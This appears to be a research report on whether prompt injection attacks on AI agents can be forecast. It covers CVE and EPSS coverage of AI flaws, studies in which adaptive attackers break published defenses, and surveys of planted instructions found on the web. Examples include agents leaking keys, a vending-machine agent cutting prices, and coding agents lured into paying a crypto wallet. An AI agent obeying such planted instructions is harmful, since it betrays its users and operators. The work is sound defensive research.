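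NVIDIA suggests asking whether a problem is specific enough to one model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. Forecasters could similarly ask whether a forecast is specific enough to help someone decide what to fix. A forecast that someone somewhere will attempt a prompt injection next month would almost certainly be right, but it would be too general to help.

### Which AI flaws get a CVE

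The CVE Program has been working on rules for AI since at least August 2024, when it formed a working group. According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, the group initially thought that a prompt injection generally shouldn't get a CVE if it only evades detection, but can get one if it causes a familiar kind of security failure, such as exposing personal data. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the program, heard that the group was drafting a document. By October the Board was reviewing a draft playbook that covered prompt injection, and members were still discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. The working group emphasized that most problems arise in applications, not in the models.

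Vendors also set their own policies on which flaws get CVEs. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and generally assigns identifiers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to problems on its own servers. Under that policy, the email assistant's flaw would probably get no CVE even if the assistant leaked data every time. Microsoft did issue one for EchoLeak, which affected a hosted service. Whether a flaw appears in the data can therefore depend on who made the product.

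Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed Guan's findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical and paid a $100 bounty, Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 but called the problem a known architectural limitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of them assigned a CVE or published an advisory. This case would therefore be missing from the data of a forecasting model trained on CVEs, whether or not attackers later used the method.

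A similar but apparently less harmful flaw did get a CVE in May 2026. The project behind nnU-Net, an image-analysis tool, passed the text of every new GitHub issue to a Claude agent that could run commands. An outsider could steer the agent into posting comments or changing labels on the issue. The maintainers fixed this in version 2.4.1, so the flaw had the version history that a CVE record needs.

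The nnU-Net flaw is one of 19 CVEs that GCVE had listed by mid-October 2026 under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the weakness type closest to prompt injection. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* shows that the official notes direct some indirect injections and jailbreaks to other categories, so the true number is probably higher. But some of the 19 are mostly ordinary bugs, such as one in a small calculator tool for agents, which ran any code a user typed in as a mathematical expression.

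CISA rated exploitation for nine of ten recent entries on the list. It found no active exploitation and a public proof of concept for only one. This is weak evidence that attackers ignore prompt injection. If attackers exploited these flaws at the 6.4% rate that the EPSS developers recorded for other CVEs, a sample of nine would contain no exploited flaw about 55% of the time. CISA also made its ratings within three days of publication, too early to catch most later attacks.

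Some of the ratings may have been wrong from the start. In March 2026, researchers publicly described a flaw in Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents. The CVE followed in August and labeled its link to the researchers' article "exploit". CISA still recorded the flaw's exploitation status as none rather than as a public proof of concept.

### AI products on the list of exploited vulnerabilities

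CISA's KEV list includes AI products. Langflow, a tool for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen, has at least two entries. CISA added one on 25 March 2026, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports another in August.

LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from many companies, also has at least two. One is an SQL injection in the code that checks access keys. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports that attackers exploited it within days of its disclosure. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* describes the other as a command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the computer.

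The table adds EPSS scores from Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, an analysis by a security company.

| Product | CVE | Type of flaw | EPSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection | 99.84% |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208 | SQL injection | 89.42% |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection | 83.01% |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection | 17.35% |

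All four are code flaws that an attacker can exploit without persuading a model to do anything. Expel attributes the Langflow flaws to parts of the program that run code or workflows without properly checking who sent the request. On 2 September, CISA added further flaws, including ones in LiteLLM, the workflow tool Kestra and the web framework Starlette. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents these additions as a sign that attackers are interested in the systems around AI.

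Attackers evidently find it worthwhile to break into agent-building tools by conventional means. CISA's list shows much less about prompt injection, because it includes only flaws that have a CVE. Comment and Control has none, so it could not appear there however many people used it.

The high EPSS scores in the table are encouraging, but they don't prove that EPSS predicted the attacks. Expel gives no dates for the scores, and at least one probably dates from after the attacks, since Expel mentions the KEV entry beside it. EPSS takes into account news coverage and public exploit code, which both tend to increase once attacks begin. A fair test would use the scores from the day before the first known attack.

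Expel also reports that 4.2% of more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs have evidence of exploitation. It counts proofs of concept and EPSS scores as evidence, so the figure is not a rate of real attacks and can't be used to check EPSS. The figure may also reflect how Expel selected cases, since nine of the ten products it profiles have exactly three CVEs with such evidence, the same number it discusses for each of them.

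### What an EPSS score means for a prompt injection

Two of the CVEs in Expel's analysis resemble prompt injection. A 2023 flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, let an attacker's text make a math feature run code. Its EPSS score is 39.65%. A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could let planted text trigger a command without the user's approval. Its score is 0.97%, about a fortieth of the LangChain flaw's.

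The difference doesn't show that LangChain is forty times easier to hijack, because the LangChain flaw has had much longer to accumulate references and exploit code, both of which affect the score, and no EPSS input measures how readily a model follows planted instructions. Expel presents the scores as probabilities of exploitation in the next 30 days, but one of the other scores it lists is 100%, so Expel may have rounded some scores or confused them with the percentile ranks that EPSS also publishes.

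Even a correct score would be nearly impossible to check with so few cases. Suppose EPSS gave each of the 19 CVEs in the prompt injection category a score of 1%. If attacks on different CVEs were independent, there would be no attacks in 83% of months if the scores were accurate, and in 38% of months if the true probability was 5%. A month with no attacks therefore wouldn't show whether the scores were accurate or five times too low.

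EPSS was trained on more than 12,000 exploited CVEs, nearly all of them ordinary software flaws. Its score for a prompt injection is best read as an estimate for an ordinary flaw with a similar CVE record. That estimate may be reasonable when the injection leads to a familiar kind of bug, but the score provides little information about the AI model.

### The 2026 change at the National Vulnerability Database

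Until 15 April 2026, NIST aimed to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE in the US National Vulnerability Database, which it runs. It now adds them only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria, which take account of whether the software counts as critical (NIST, 2026). Other CVEs are still listed but marked as lowest priority, although users can ask NIST to analyze a particular one. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organization that assigned the CVE has already provided one.

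NIST made the change because it couldn't keep up. It processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. It moved its backlog of CVEs published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

The policy isn't specific to AI, but it probably affects small agent tools more than browsers or operating systems, which are more likely to count as critical. Severity scores should remain available, since all ten of the recent prompt injection records on GCVE's page include one from the organization that assigned the CVE. However, customers will less often get a second opinion like the one that exposed the disagreement over EchoLeak. Product data is a bigger gap, since only three of the ten records include the standard product identifier that many scanners use to find affected software.

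Scanner coverage of AI tools was already uneven. Expel checked whether three commercial scanners could detect the flaws it had selected, and coverage ranged from 100% for Langflow to 22% for Hugging Face's software. NIST has always given priority to flaws on the KEV list, so a flaw in an obscure agent tool may get full data only after attackers have used it, when a forecast is much less useful.

### What the sensors would see

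The pattern-matching sensors behind EPSS are well suited to detecting attacks on the Langflow flaws, because the attacker has to send a particular kind of request to an exposed server. They are less suited to detecting planted instructions, which have no fixed wording. A hijacked assistant also acts through the user's own account, so the theft looks like the assistant sending an email in network traffic.

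In Comment and Control, the stolen keys left through GitHub itself, for example as an entry in a log or a finding in a security review. A rule that blocked connections to unfamiliar websites would not have stopped the theft. Scans of public web pages can find planted instructions, but they can't show whether an agent obeyed them.

The company that runs an agent can see much more. It can compare the user's request with the text the agent read and the action the agent then took. Suppose an email provider handles 10 million summaries a month, 100 of which involve a hijacking. A detector that catches 80% of hijackings and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 normal summaries would produce 80 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff could check that many, subject to privacy rules, and the results would form a record of real attacks. Outside forecasters could use that record only if the provider shared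 it.

### Whether the past is a guide

Forecasters of attacks on ordinary software must also account for change. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Ben Edwards of Empirical Security described signs that CVE publication had recently grown, but cautioned that flaws found by AI still need human review before they become CVEs. If the number of CVEs doubled and attackers exploited the same number as before, the exploited share would fall from 6.4% to 3.2%. The developers of EPSS can adjust for such changes by retraining the model on thousands of recent examples.

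Forecasters have no comparable data for agents, and agents can change faster. In the public hijacking competition, attacks succeeded about 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. Switching an assistant from Gemini to Claude could therefore cut its risk by that factor overnight, even if attackers did nothing differently.

Fixes can be just as hard to interpret, because a fix may block the original wording of an attack without removing the weakness. With ordinary software, a forecaster can usually treat a patched version as safe from the old exploit. After Guan's report, Google added warnings to its agent's instructions and Anthropic removed one of its agent's tools. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still works in principle with a modified payload, although he had not attempted a full bypass.

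Because the weakness has persisted, and entrants in the competition hijacked all 13 models, next year's models will probably be open to some injections too. But nobody can yet forecast well how often attackers will succeed against a particular product.

### What can be forecast now, and what is missing

Security teams can already use EPSS for code flaws in agent software. Langflow and LiteLLM, for example, have version numbers, CVEs and servers that attackers can reach over the network, just as other software does. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, proposes sorting CVEs into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those that involve attacks on AI itself. Forecasters could then check whether EPSS works equally well for each group.

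Many prompt injection CVEs combine a weakness in the model with an ordinary bug. In August 2026, for example, Amazon disclosed that a crafted prompt could make its Strands agent tools run code without the required human approval. Version 0.8.5 fixed the missing approval step, which forecasters can treat like any other bug, but it did not make the underlying model less likely to follow a malicious prompt.

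For the model-level part, forecasting the rate of hijackings may be better than forecasting what happens to each flaw. Providers could report the number of confirmed hijackings per million email summaries, along with the type of agent and the date of the model. Insurers similarly estimate the rate of car accidents without predicting which car will crash. Forecasters would not have to decide whether two wordings are the same vulnerability, but providers would need to agree on what counts as a hijacking.

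Better reporting could supply some of the missing records. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI, disclosure programs that protect researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system would be especially useful in a case like Comment and Control, where one pattern affected three companies. Keller also points to the AI Vulnerability Database, which classifies AI failures, and recommends that organizations keep their own registers of weaknesses that have no CVE.

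Flaw reports would still show only what researchers can do, so forecasters would also need reports of real incidents. These omit thefts that victims didn't notice, and they usually don't include the number of agents in use. Fifty reported hijackings would be alarming among 10,000 agents but much less so among a billion. Only providers have both numbers, and they may be reluctant to publish figures that make their products look unsafe.

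## How much stronger do attacks become when someone adapts them to the target?

Adapting an attack to its target can raise its success rate from near zero to more than 90%, even against defenses built to stop it. The increase varies widely, so the original rate is a poor predictor of how often a determined attacker could succeed. Adaptation has helped least where attackers had only a few tries, and where the agent's design blocked the harmful action regardless of how the model responded.

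### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, so it measures resistance to known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how the target responds and revises the attack. Adaptive tests cost more and are harder to run, so many researchers still rely on static ones. But a developer can pass a static test by training a model on attacks that resemble the list, without making it much safer against other attacks.

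*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that most adaptive attacks share. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores each by how close it came to the goal, and uses the most promising to guide the next round. Four families of attack follow this loop. In gradient attacks, a program calculates which changes to the text would help most, usually with access to the model's internals. In reinforcement learning, a language model learns to write attacks by getting a reward when one works. In search attacks, a language model keeps rewriting the best attempts so far. In the fourth family, people work by trial and error.

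Researchers saw the weakness of static tests years earlier with image classifiers, which often mislabel a picture that someone has altered slightly. Leading conferences published defenses against this, but variants of simple, known attacks kept breaking them. These attacks usually needed little computing power and only had to be adjusted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers who defend language models have largely forgotten this.

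### Twelve published defenses

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses whose original reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. The defenses add instructions to the prompt, train the model on examples of attacks, screen text with a separate detector, or run a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defense, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

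Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks while reading planted instructions. One defense, Spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside material. Static attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injection, the rates were 2% and 96%.

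The table shows some of the combinations of model and defense. PIGuard is a detector. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action.

| Defense | Model | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
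| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

Static attacks never succeeded against four of these six combinations, but adaptive attacks on those four succeeded at rates from 47% to 89%. Spotlighting made almost no difference to Gemini. It seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, although the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. PIGuard also made attacks on Gemini slower and less successful. A developer who has passed only a static test would have a weak case for claiming the "strong mitigation" that lowers an AIVSS score by a third.

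### Better attacks or more attempts?

The table exaggerates how much the attacks themselves improved. The static rate counts one prepared attack per scenario, while the search could make up to 800 attempts and counted as a success if any of them worked. An attack with an independent 1% chance of working on each try would almost certainly work at least once in 800 tries, even if it never improved.

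Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of Gemini. They refined each attack on one set of invented conversations, then measured how often the finished text worked on new ones. One scenario closely matches the email assistant example, with a passport number as the target. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, the best text from one search method worked in 99.8% of the new conversations. Creating a highly successful attack on that model cost less than $10.

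Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with examples of safe responses. The team first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks it had developed against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. But when the researchers adapted attacks to Gemini 2.5, the best attack extracted the passport number in 53.6% of email conversations and 94.6% of conversations about a calendar event. The 18% and 94.6% are not exactly comparable, because the replayed attacks used other tools and more kinds of data. Even so, Shi and colleagues say that the 18% alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness.

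Training cut attack success rates by about 47% on average and nearly eliminated one kind of attack that appends random-looking text. Adding a warning against revealing private information after the untrusted text reduced the 94.6% success rate to 6.2%, but it could also stop the assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to.

Adaptation did not always make attacks stronger. Shi and colleagues tested three attack methods against eight defenses on Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks adapted to the defense did at least as well as attacks developed on the undefended model. In the other eight, they did worse. The researchers suspect that some defenses give an attack program confusing feedback without making the model safer. A tester should therefore try both kinds and count the more successful result.

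### Low averages in public competitions

Public competitions are adaptive tests with human attackers, who see the agent's responses and try again. Their overall success rates can understate how vulnerable the agents are. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, but participants got every model to break its rules in every way the organizers had specified. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

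Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some not in the competition. With one attempt, the attacks made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attempts, they succeeded against most models in nearly all scenarios. A static test can therefore be demanding if its attacks are good and recent enough.

The later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe had a similar gap between the average attempt and the best ones. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one person hijacked it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. When the organizers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker who starts with a text that has already worked therefore has a much better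 chance of success than 0.5%.

Nasr and colleagues held their own competition, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At most 2.4% of submissions got past MELON on any model, but participants produced 69 successful attacks on it. Participants and the automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. The participants as a group succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The group did better partly because many people tried independently, while the search had one run.

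The researcher tested a single email, so its 3% success rate shows only that this wording rarely works, not how well the best wording would do. If she had tested many different emails and averaged 3%, a few of them might have worked most of the time.

### From a few successes to many

Automated attackers had improved considerably by 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack model trained alongside defending models, with each side improving in response to the other. In a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attack model hijacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Less than a year earlier, human attackers had outperformed automated ones in Nasr and colleagues' comparison.

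OpenAI also let the attack model practice on a simulation of the AI-run vending machine in its office. The resulting attacks worked on the real machine's agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and canceled another customer's order. An attacker who can build or rent a close copy of the target doesn't need to do the noisy practice runs on the target.

GPT-Red needed as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of its kind, but a much smaller model can also learn to attack. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an openly available model with about 4 billion parameters. At first, all of its attacks on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, failed, so the training had no successes to reward.

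Reinforcement learning compares attempts within a group, so a group teaches the attacker something only if it contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attempts is useful is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

A success rate of 3% can give an attacker a usable starting point, even if it looks harmless. If attempts are independent, a group of ten has about a 26% chance of including at least one success, compared with zero when the success rate is zero.

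Yin and colleagues got their first successes by training the attacker on an easier model, GPT-5 nano, then on Luna and finally on Terra. In a set of tasks involving GitHub, the last stage of training raised the attacker's success rate on Terra from 1.9% to 29.2%. When the researchers skipped Luna, the attacker had no successes in 1,800 attempts on Terra before training there, and training raised the rate to only 1.2%.

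The next table gives results for the full benchmark of 560 test cases. The attacker had trained on Luna and Terra but not on the other four models. For Luna and Terra, the middle column shows the result of training directly on that model, and for the other four it shows the result of a standard static attack.

| Target | Simpler approach | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, ten attempts |
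|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 2.9% | 7.3% |

The one-attempt column excludes the effect of repeated attempts, so it shows that the attacks themselves had improved. However, the benchmark includes the GitHub tasks used in training, which raise the overall figures. On shopping tasks, which the attacker had not trained on, it succeeded against Terra in 7.9% of single attempts.

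Sol was the most resistant target in the table. OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks and reports that it fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Yin and colleagues had a higher success rate against Sol with an attacker trained on other models, but they used indirect injections and different tasks, so the two rates aren't comparable. A low attack success rate against a strong adaptive attacker is still much better evidence of security than a low rate against a static list of attacks.

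### When an adaptive attack fails

A failed attempt at adaptation is hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a defense and reports testing it with PISmith, an existing program for training attackers. In most configurations, PISmith never found a successful attack, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper therefore does not claim that the defense can withstand adaptive attacks. This was sensible, because Yin and colleagues also got a 0% success rate when they used PISmith directly on Luna, but reached 69.6% when they changed only the order of the models it trained on.

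The attacker's budget matters too. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent about $10 and made five queries for each pairing it tested. Neither it nor the handwritten attacks ever beat the agents. These failures are useful evidence about casual attackers, but the paper points out that they set no upper bound on what better-trained attackers could do.

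Adaptive attacks can succeed more than 90% of the time, but other studies found moderate increases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static and best adaptive attack on each of several defenses. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on a small Qwen model, and by only 11.5 percentage points on a small Llama model.

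### Did the attackers have unfair advantages?

Attackers in these studies often had advantages that a real attacker might lack. Nasr and colleagues gave theirs plenty of computing power. Their search program had access to the confidence scores of the detectors it attacked, and their reinforcement learning attacker started from a private model with no safety training. They also ran the search on only 80 selected cases. Some of the defenses were only a few lines of extra instructions, which a careful company would not rely on alone. Shi and colleagues left out rate limits and monitoring, although a provider might notice an account that sends itself thousands of similar attacks.

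Some of these advantages mattered less than one might expect. On a Llama model defended by MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know about the defense and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. In every AgentDojo combination that Nasr and colleagues report, the median number of attempts before the first success was at most 110. Yin and colleagues used no internal access. However, they could not afford to train against Sol, so cost still protects some models.

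Nasr and colleagues reply that a defense must be judged against the strongest attacker. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works and has ample computing power, because a system that relies on the attacker lacking either may fail at any time. On this view, a defense that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day is not secure. The researchers wanted to know whether each defense works, and they leave it to later research to measure how little computing power is needed to break it.

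That is the right standard for a developer who claims that a defense works. It is less suitable for estimating next month's risk, because the effort an attack takes affects how many people will attempt it. None of these studies measured whether anyone outside research would make that effort. For the email assistant, the 3% is best treated as a rough minimum for what a skilled attacker could achieve against the same version, but it doesn't indicate how many skilled attackers will try.

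### Agents that cannot take the harmful action

All 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke are designed to make the model resist an attack or to detect one. Another approach assumes that the model may be fooled and limits what the agent can do if it is. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL, which uses this approach, divides the work between two language models. One plans the task by writing a program that lists the steps and tools. The other reads untrusted material but cannot change the plan.

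Suppose the email assistant uses this design. When the user asks for a summary, the first model writes a program that fetches the latest email and summarizes it. The program has no step for sending mail, so a hidden instruction to forward the passport number does nothing, however well the attacker writes it. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their search tests because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. They caution that such designs suit only some tasks. For example, the designs don't suit a user who asks the assistant to do whatever an email requests, because the email then has to influence the plan.

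CaMeL also has drawbacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from CaMeL's developers that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, while processing almost three times as much text. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than simple filters.

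An attacker may be able to corrupt the information an agent's plan uses without changing the plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that planting false data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal rules. Stricter tracking of where data came from reduced the success rate to zero, but the paper notes that complete rules are much harder to write for real products than for a benchmark.

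Progent, another system of this kind, checks each action against a list of what the agent may do. In Narisetty and colleagues' test on an agent built on a small Qwen model, Progent lowered the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one handwritten adaptive attack, so this is weak evidence by itself, but *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar result with an automated attacker. Of five defenses that had held static attacks to near zero on GPT-4o mini, Progent was the only one that adaptation did not weaken. The attack success rate against PIGuard, for example, rose from 0% to 28.0%.

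Ordinary code can also check what leaves the system. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine setups. Every defense that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that checked each response in code before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is easiest to build when the developer knows exactly which secrets must never get out. An email assistant is harder to protect because its user may want to send a passport number to an airline.

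Designs that restrict the agent have held up better so far, but they have had much less adaptive testing than the defenses that failed. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers were similarly confident in those defenses before anyone adapted attacks to them. They also expect restricted agents to be harder to attack, since the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow. If the email assistant could write only to people in the user's address book, the researcher's email would fail, but a similar email from a dishonest colleague might still work.

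## Have real attackers taken up the attacks that researchers published?

A few attackers have. In 2026 one used prompt injection to take over a software company's release process, and another used it to steal crypto tokens worth about $150,000 or more. When researchers searched the public web for planted instructions, they found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI crawlers away, with hardly any data theft. This doesn't conflict with the two attacks, because the searches didn't cover the places those attackers used.

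### Two searches of the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. The researchers first looked for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches came from articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

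Google found no significant use of the prompts for stealing data that security researchers had published in 2025. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it gave looked like an experiment by the site's author. Some pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these instructions were unlikely to work. Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. One site owner tried to keep AI agents away by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

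Google repeated the search on several monthly archives and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year. But Google did not give the counts, and a 32% rise could easily be chance if the numbers were small, such as an increase from 25 cases to 33.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, working with Giancarlo Pellegrino, counted prompt injections on the web for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, for 3,963 phrases. They added 3,346 results from Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected computers. Of the 31,206 matches, 15,387 were instructions aimed at an AI, spread over 11,722 pages. About 8 pages in a million in the Common Crawl data contained one.

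Few of the people behind these injections seem to have written their own. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and the most common one, which tells the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. The table shows what the injections were for, and some had more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI's work | 8,894 | 1,864 |
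| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improving a reputation or promoting a product | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Disruption mostly means making the AI produce rubbish, such as random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class it as offensive, but its main targets include crawlers that copy websites, and about 80% of all the injections were in content from the sites' own operators. An owner who tells a crawler to print random numbers is causing a nuisance without stealing anything. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model) and four targeted other secrets.

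Many of the injections were also old. Khodayari and colleagues checked earlier Common Crawl copies of the affected pages, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. So most of these pages were not part of a sudden wave of attacks in 2025.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by having 13 models summarize the pages they came from, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given the page as plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models in that format. Plain text leaves out the page's code, which contains clues that a passage is invisible to human readers.

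Some of the low rates for other formats are misleading. When models received the complete response from the web server, about a quarter of the trials ended in an error because the page was too long, so the models in those trials could not have followed the instructions. Even so, the rates are far below the 90% or more that attackers have reached in laboratories by adapting an attack to its target, as one would expect from stock phrases that nobody had adapted.

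### Reports from companies that sell defenses

Security companies describe a more serious threat. Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint, Check Point and Zscaler all sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to emphasize the danger. Their evidence is still useful, although most of it is about attempted attacks.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported the most elaborate attempt in December 2025. It was a page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and it contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The attacker used transparent text, several languages, encoded text and a script that assembled the instruction only after the page had loaded. Labels in the page's code, such as "Layer 1", numbered the methods. The attacker had evidently worked through a list of known tricks to make money, the kind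 of effort Google rarely saw. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad reviewer in real use.

Unit 42 describes twelve other cases and rates them all by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which methods succeed. It therefore rates a hidden instruction to "delete your database" as Critical, even though this would do nothing to an agent without a database. Instructions to produce irrelevant output made up 28.6% of what Unit 42 detected. Data destruction made up 14.2%, so a reader who saw only the severity labels might think that one in seven injections was causing critical damage.

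In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes injections that Forcepoint found with four search phrases. One demands a secret access key, and Sewani classes it as data theft. But it also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", a common name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a training exercise. The injection Sewani considers the most technically sophisticated tries to make the AI refuse to answer. Its label in the page's code includes "AI funnies". Sewani suspects the label is a disguise, but it could also be accurate.

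Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but describes only the text on the pages, not any agent that obeyed it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Sewani takes the templates that several sites share as a sign of organized tooling. Copying is a simpler explanation, given how often Khodayari and colleagues found the same few templates.

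Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that indirect injection has moved from proof of concept to routine use. Two of its three pieces of evidence are Khodayari and colleagues' count and Forcepoint's ten cases. These show that people routinely plant instructions, but not that criminals routinely profit from them. The report's most alarming examples, such as an AI browser that revealed a user's saved passwords, come from controlled tests.

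The third piece of evidence is Check Point's own data, in which detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Long inputs are typical of agents that read documents and web pages, so this could be a real increase in indirect injection. It could also come partly from a change in what customers' agents read, since a detector will make more mistakes if it processes more text that merely discusses attacks. Check Point Research's summary of the report says more cautiously that the pattern suggests injection is becoming "more operationally relevant".

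Check Point also reports that attackers' most common goal in late 2025 was to extract the system prompt. Rojas-Carulla explains in *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026* that the company's data for that period came partly from customers' systems and partly from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, an online hacking game. The game's players may have quite different goals from thieves.

In July 2026 Zscaler reported two campaigns that look more like ordinary crime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them. One site posed as documentation for a programming library. The attacker used hidden text to instruct coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 license key, and to guide them through paying the attacker's crypto wallet. The other site impersonated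 DeBank, a service for tracking crypto investments, and contained instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative version.

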